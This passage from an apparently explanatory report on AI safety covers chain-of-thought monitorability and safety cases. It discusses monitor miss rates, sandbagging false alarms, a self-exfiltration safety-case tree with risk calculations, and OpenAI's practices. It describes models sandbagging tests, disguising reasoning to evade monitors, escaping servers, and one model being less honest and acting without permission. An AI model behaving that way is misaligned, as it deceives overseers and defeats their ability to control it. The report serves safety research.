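Monitorability scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute numbers, because many of the faults in a test affect both models being compared. A comparison is also informative even if nobody knows what score would be safe. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the released tests to compare a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. It reports that the two match on the process tests and on one test with an encoded hint.

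Such comparisons still need to use the same monitor and give it the same material. They also need to account for the length of the CoTs, because a model may score higher only by writing more. The choice of formula can change the result too. When Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to explain how hints and similar changes affected its answers, its score on one logic test rose by about 12 points when calculated with the upper limit for sensitivity, but fell by about 6 with the lower limit.

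Their training generally raised scores. The largest gain was in a Mistral model, which went from 46 to 76 out of 100 using the upper limit and from 37 to 62 using the lower. This may be a real improvement in candour, but the training rewarded or demonstrated the kind of openness that the tests measure. They didn't check whether the improvement carried over to tests of independently verified misbehaviour, or to models told to conceal their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues advise against using their own scores as a training goal, since a model may learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of monitorability if the developer trained the model to get it.

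### Warnings of decline

A fall in the score can be a useful warning even if nobody knows how well the score predicts serious harm. For example, OpenAI's standard tests showed that GPT-6 Astra's CoT contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' CoTs did, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Scores on some tests stayed close to perfect, and much of the decline seems to have come from Astra writing less. The rise in Astra's CoT controllability is a separate warning. Van Deventer and colleagues found no consistent relationship between controllability and these scores.

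A drop in a monitorability score can be a false alarm. OpenAI saw the score on its sandbagging test fall late in a model's reinforcement learning, as if the model had begun to hide what it was doing. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. On many questions it had just made mistakes, and by chance it made more of them in the runs that tempted it to sandbag. The monitor was then marked down for not attributing these mistakes to sandbagging.

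They corrected this by splitting the 30 answers the model gives under each condition, using 60% to decide whether the temptation had a real effect on a question and the other 40% to calculate the score. This way, the luck that gets a question selected doesn't also raise its score. Too few questions are then selected late in training to report a score, and reporting none is more accurate than reporting a decline.

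### A determined adversary

A good comparison or a stable trend doesn't show how a monitor would do against someone trying hard to beat it. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured miss rate of a monitor OpenAI formerly used in production ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how strong the red team was.

The difference matters a great deal if an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 5% at a miss rate of 0.5% and about 90% at a miss rate of 20.8%. A developer who had tested the monitor only against the weak red team would have no reason to expect a 90% chance.

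A stronger red team gives a more cautious estimate, but nobody can be sure that the team is as strong as a future model or human attacker. A developer who wants to rely on the result therefore needs a separate argument that the test attacks were at least as hard to catch as real ones would be. Griffin and colleagues consider making such an argument convincing an open problem.

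## How monitorability can enter a safety case

A developer with monitorability test results still has to argue from them that a particular model is safe in a particular use. A safety case sets out that argument, with the evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and many other industries have adopted them since. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) suggests that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic doubts that anyone can mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety. It wants an argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

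### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could use. The table adds the part CoT monitoring could play in each, drawing on Schulz's roadmap.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Possible part for CoT monitoring | Does it presuppose good values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any plausible use | None, if the model is harmless even with its CoT | No |
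| Control | The model might try, but safeguards would stop it | Catching harmful plans while the model is in use | No |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't choose to | Looking for bad intentions in red-team tests before release | No, but it has to show them |
| Deference | Another AI system, which the developer trusts, vouches for the model | Reading a CoT that people can't follow | Yes, in the AI that vouches |

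Schulz ranks these arguments from easiest to hardest to make, and a developer needs a harder one only when the easier ones fail. Until October 2025, developers had relied mostly on arguments from inability, but these were already becoming less viable. Anthropic had raised the protection level for Claude Opus 4 because of its weapons-related capabilities, and OpenAI had added monitors to GPT-5 that could withhold dangerous biological and chemical information.

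A control argument is about whether the safeguards would stop the model if it were trying to cause harm. For the argument to hold, the monitor has to work for as long as the model is in use, on far more text than people could read.

In a trustworthiness argument, the monitor has to work only during red-teaming. The developer searches the CoTs for bad intentions and treats their absence as evidence that the model has none. There are fewer CoTs to read, so people can do more of the reading. But the developer has to establish monitorability before alignment, because the monitoring is part of the evidence for alignment. If nobody could establish monitorability without first establishing alignment, the argument would be circular.

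If only another AI could follow a model's CoT, the developer would have to rely on that AI's report of what the CoT contained. Schulz notes that a control argument might then turn out to be a deference argument, which needs evidence that the AI monitor is both competent and trustworthy.

### A case for one hazard

Schulz's two-part case combines an inability argument with a control argument. The example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's servers. The claims form a tree:

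- The model will not copy itself out of the servers.
  - It can't do this without reasoning in its CoT.
  - If it reasons towards doing this in its CoT, the monitor will catch it.
    - The reasoning will be readable.
    - The monitor will flag readable reasoning of this kind.

To support the claim that the model needs its CoT, the developer runs the usual tests of dangerous abilities without letting the model reason in writing. If the model might be sandbagging, interpreting the results requires an assumption about its values. Supervised training on correct answers would remove much of that worry, but only for tasks with known answers. So the developer would have to test smaller tasks that an escape involves, such as finding a weakness in a network, and argue that a model that fails at those without a CoT would also fail to escape without one.

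To support the claim that the reasoning will be readable, the developer has the model try to hide its reasoning from a monitor, with increasing help. For control arguments, Schulz holds that if any prompt lets the model evade the monitor, the developer must assume that the model has this ability. A widely used model will probably encounter descriptions of how to evade monitors, including in research papers. The result depends on the model really trying, so this claim is very vulnerable to sandbagging.

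The claim that the monitor will flag readable reasoning is easier to test without the model's cooperation, because people or other models can write the examples. But the claim can still depend on assumptions about the monitor's values. Schulz's sketch requires the monitor to have both the ability and the propensity to flag such reasoning. An older, weaker monitor is less likely to have aims of its own, but it may also miss more.

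A complete case would also need to show that a person or automatic system will act on the flag before the copy is finished. Schulz says that a separate argument must cover any route to catastrophe that involves no readable reasoning. The developer would have to make similar arguments for hazards other than self-exfiltration.

### Why the case needs less than full faithfulness

Models sometimes use a hint without mentioning it, or write justifications that have nothing to do with how they reached an answer. Schulz accepts this evidence and agrees that a CoT can't be treated as a true record of everything that influenced the model.

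The case still holds because of a distinction Schulz takes from Emmons and colleagues. In "CoT-as-rationalization", the model could have reached its answer without the CoT, which it may have produced afterwards as an explanation. In "CoT-as-computation", the model needs the CoT to reach the answer. Schulz read the evidence in 2025 as showing that models can't be trusted to report their reasoning in the first situation but do report it faithfully in the second.

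If copying itself out of the servers is too hard for the model to plan silently, any serious attempt will require CoT-as-computation. The developer can then tolerate a lot of unfaithfulness elsewhere. It can let the model reason silently about harmless tasks, because in tests without a CoT the model was free to reason silently as much as it could, and this wasn't enough for an escape.

Suppose a model silently guesses that a user wants a flattering answer and then invents a paragraph of reasons for it. Its CoT is unfaithful, but this barely weakens the safety case if the model would need hours of written reasoning to get past the servers' defences. A more serious problem would be a CoT that contained those hours of reasoning but looked like routine network maintenance. For the safety case, a CoT is therefore "readable" only if a monitor can tell what the reasoning is for, as well as follow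 each step.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the developer has estimated the chance that each of the three supporting claims fails. The figures are invented, and each is the chance of failure if the model is misaligned:

- 2% that it can plan an escape silently, despite the test results
- 5% that it can disguise the reasoning it writes
- 3% that the monitor misses readable reasoning

To escape, the model needs at least one of these failures, so its chance of escaping is at most their sum, 10%. This limit holds even if the failures tend to happen together. (If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 9.7%.) Suppose also that the developer puts the chance of misalignment at 10%, and that an aligned model would not try to escape. Then:

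risk ≤ 10% × (2% + 5% + 3%) = 1%

The developer doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned, but the result depends heavily on the estimate of misalignment. A developer with no evidence about the model's values might have to assume that it is misaligned, and the limit would then be 10%. That is surely too high for an event that might be irreversible.

The 3% has to cover the whole time the model is in use. If it is instead the chance that the monitor misses a single attempt, and the developer keeps using the model after each blocked one, a model that makes ten independent attempts has a 26% chance of getting past the monitor at least once. If the developer withdraws the model at the first alarm, the chance stays at 3%.

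The figures must also be conditional on misalignment. Imagine 1,000 models that all seem unable to plan an escape silently, of which 900 are aligned and 100 misaligned. Five of the aligned models can actually do it, because the test wasn't perfect. So can 40 of the misaligned ones, mostly because they were sandbagging. This part of the risk is therefore 4%, since 40 of the 1,000 models are both misaligned and able to plan an escape silently. A developer who instead multiplied the overall rate of 4.5% (45 of 1,000) by the 10% chance of misalignment would get 0.45%, about a ninth of the correct figure. The overall rate is misleading because it includes 900 aligned models that had no reason to fake the result.

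A developer has to estimate these conditional figures from models trained or instructed to misbehave, and then argue that a naturally misaligned model would be no harder to catch.

Sandbagging could corrupt the first two figures at once. Let *s* be the chance that a misaligned model successfully fakes both the test of silent ability and the test of disguise. In the worst case, a model that can do this can also escape, so the limit on its chance of escaping becomes:

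*s* + (1 − *s*) × 10%

| Chance that a misaligned model fakes both tests | Limit on escape, given misalignment | Limit on risk, if misalignment is 10% likely | Highest chance of misalignment that keeps the limit at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 28% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 1% |

The last column shows how much evidence of alignment the developer needs. If a misaligned model would always fake the tests, the limit on the risk equals the chance of misalignment, so monitoring doesn't help and the developer has to rely on a trustworthiness argument. If it would fake them half the time, monitoring still helps, but the developer has to show that the chance of misalignment is below 2%.

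Another safeguard can make up some of the difference. If the developer also had a sandbox that stopped nine in ten of the attempts that got past the monitor, the 5.5% in the third row would fall to 0.55% without any further evidence about the model's values. But a sandbox that stops nine in ten attempts overall might stop fewer of these, because a model that can fool a monitor may also be unusually good at escaping from sandboxes.

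### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases but doesn't present them as complete. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the complexity added by each new level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

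The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several guidelines that would support claims in a case like Schulz's. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's CoT, which would help keep the reasoning readable. Developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. A live monitor should catch as much misaligned behaviour as possible, alert someone on call, and automatically pause the affected run before the behaviour leads to harm. The guidelines also call for unalterable records of what agents did.

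The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* gives more of the outline, including worst-case stress tests, written dissents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz thinks that even the full list wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but that OpenAI should still follow it. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This would be a useful addition, because a blocked escape attempt is strong evidence that the model is misaligned, and the 10% in the calculation would no longer be defensible after one.

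Wang, Low and colleagues describe monitorability as "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases, and in the same study they predict that models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs. Both can be true because a monitor can also use actions or internal activity. But if OpenAI's safety cases currently rely on the CoT, OpenAI will need to replace that evidence as it weakens.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as more people get access to the model. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access, after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that OpenAI shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

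This arrangement makes monitorability most important when a developer knows least about the model's values. Test results also go out of date fastest at that point, because training keeps changing the model. The developer would have to repeat the tests during the training run, or show that training was unlikely to have changed the results.

Alignment evidence can still decide whether a model gets released. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. Mowshowitz, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission.

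OpenAI has also invited outsiders to check some of the claims behind its cases. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo will assess about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training gave the models no incentive for it.
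- Models don't resort to it even in demanding tests and red-teaming.
- No model has tried it while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned its way towards it, monitors could detect that reasoning.

The claim that models have not attempted subversion relies heavily on monitors being able to detect subversive reasoning. If they can't, a clean record of internal use is much less reassuring. Apollo can examine training incentives without relying on the finished model's good behaviour, since it will have access to training data and intervention records as well as to models. It plans to publish two reports, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of an earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

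### Proposals for the industry

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed four norms that would make these arguments easier to support. It recommended that developers publish tests of monitorability and report the results in model cards, the documents that describe a model at release. It also asked them to avoid training CoTs to "look nice", to prefer designs that need a written CoT for long reasoning, and to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its CoT much less legible.

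The forum does not recommend that developers publish the CoTs themselves, because public scrutiny might push developers to tidy up the reasoning. It also says that other considerations may outweigh its norms. For example, process supervision, which trains a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as the result, might be worth some loss of monitorability. A safety case would have to be stricter, because a good reason for training on the CoT doesn't make the CoT more reliable as evidence.

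OpenAI now includes monitorability results in its system cards, and has added them to the cards for older models back to o3. These results let outsiders track how monitorability changes across models. The forum's suggested tests measure clarity, coherence and faithfulness, but Schulz's case also requires knowing what the model could hide if it tried.

Redwood Research wants developers to track and report opaque serial depth, which they can calculate while the design is still relatively easy to change. Sheffield and colleagues also want companies to say whether they trained a model on the outputs of another model with much greater depth. A shallow model might learn skills this way that it could not have developed by itself. Sheffield and colleagues are especially worried that it might learn to hide messages in its CoT. This would not be apparent from a low depth figure for the finished model.

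In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits to how far they push their models. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit to not crossing a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as "the development of a successor to CoT monitors".

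The argument for a limit is that monitoring may not keep up. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring are unlikely to progress fast enough for developers to use all of those advances. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, without knowing which, and expects models to recognise tests more often. Pachocki wants developers to have shared norms for red-teaming the safety cases by the time anyone first uses such models. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that the proposal doesn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

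Perplexity is a reasonable basis for a limit on silent reasoning, since the two are closely related. It is a much weaker guide to whether a model can disguise its CoT, because reinforcement learning can increase that ability without improving perplexity. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone could have missed the whole development of reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and adds that developers use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare.

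Developers would also have to agree on what counts as a successor to CoT monitoring. A method that reads internal activity might detect plans that a model never writes down, but developers would still need to show that it worked on a misaligned model. Schulz's tree would lose the claim about needing a CoT, but its other claims would still apply, namely that the model can't disguise its internal activity and that the monitor would notice a harmful plan there. Those claims would raise the same question about the model's values.

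### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The cases proposed for AI mostly argue, once a model exists, that it is safe to deploy because tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and for which tests are only one part of the safety argument.

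They warn that a safety case written after the important decisions can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve what the developer was going to do anyway. They also fault the structure of some arguments. In one published sketch, test evidence directly supports a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. A developer would make the same mistake by concluding from a low CoT controllability score alone that a model can't hide a plan. The developer would also need to show that the model tried to do well on the test, and that the test required the same ability as hiding a plan.

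This objection applies to much of Schulz's case, which relies on tests of a finished model. But monitorability is well suited to the approach Feakins and colleagues recommend, because much of a model's monitorability depends on choices developers make before and during training. Feakins and colleagues give the example of managers weighing the risks of a design with better performance but more obscure reasoning before anyone builds it. Records of such decisions would also help with the problem of an uncooperative model, since the model cannot influence which architecture its developer chooses.

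OpenAI's September guidelines move in this direction by requiring documentation before a training run continues. But they cover only reinforcement learning, which usually starts after the developer has settled the architecture and finished most of the pretraining. Both strongly affect how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A safety case covering a model's whole lifecycle would have to start earlier.

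The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because engineers can usually explain why a design choice makes an engine safer, whereas OpenAI couldn't explain why Astra had so much more control over its CoT than earlier models. Careful records would show that a developer had tried to preserve monitorability, but only tests could show whether it had succeeded. A good safety case needs both, and the records are most useful where a model could distort the tests.

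### What should void a case

A safety case applies to a particular model in a particular use, so it should state in advance which changes would void it. A company that decides this only after seeing the result, with a model ready for release, will be tempted to conclude that the change was too small to matter.

A new architecture should void the safety case if it lets the model carry long reasoning forward in a form that nobody can read. The model might then be able to plan an escape without its CoT, and the developer would no longer learn much from testing how well it disguises written reasoning. This condition is one of the easier ones to enforce because a developer can check the architecture before training.

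A rise in silent ability should also void the safety case, but the developer has to choose a threshold. Suppose an escape requires about as much reasoning as a maths problem that takes a good student 60 minutes, and the case lapses when a model can silently solve 30-minute problems. The jump from 6-minute to 40-minute problems that UK AISI found with Astra would have crossed that threshold in a single step, so the twofold margin would not have spared the developer from having to replace the case at short notice. It would be safer for the case to lapse with every new base model until the developer has repeated the tests.

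The effect on the calculation could be large. If the chance that a misaligned model can plan an escape silently rose from 2% to 30%, the limit on its chance of escaping would rise from 10% to 38%, and the limit on the overall risk from 1% to 3.8%.

Under Schulz's standard, a single prompt that let the model hide dangerous reasoning would void a control case. Astra hid deliberate mistakes on multiple-choice questions, but this doesn't quite meet that condition for self-exfiltration, because the questions didn't require a CoT. If Astra had also hidden its work on the hard maths problem, the claim that its reasoning would be readable would be very hard to defend.

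If training graded the CoT, the developer should suspend the safety case until it has tested the model again. OpenAI's accidental grading caused no clear loss of monitorability, so a new test may well restore the case. Signs of sandbagging are more serious because they cast doubt on several claims, and repeating the same tests wouldn't help. The developer would need a different kind of evidence that is harder for the model to distort, or would have to recalculate the risk without the affected tests.

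A safety case can also fail when the model stays the same. If a company lets the model manage servers, copying itself may become a short task that needs no written plan. Tests of what the model can do without written reasoning would still be accurate, but the developer would have compared the results with the wrong task. Changing the monitor can also make the case fail, for example if a cheaper one reads only part of the traffic.

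When a safety case is void, the developer no longer has a good argument for using the model in that way, but this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The developer could take away some of the model's permissions, put it in a stronger sandbox or return to an earlier model while collecting new evidence. OpenAI's guidelines include the ability to pause a run and roll it back, and a developer needs that ability before a case fails.
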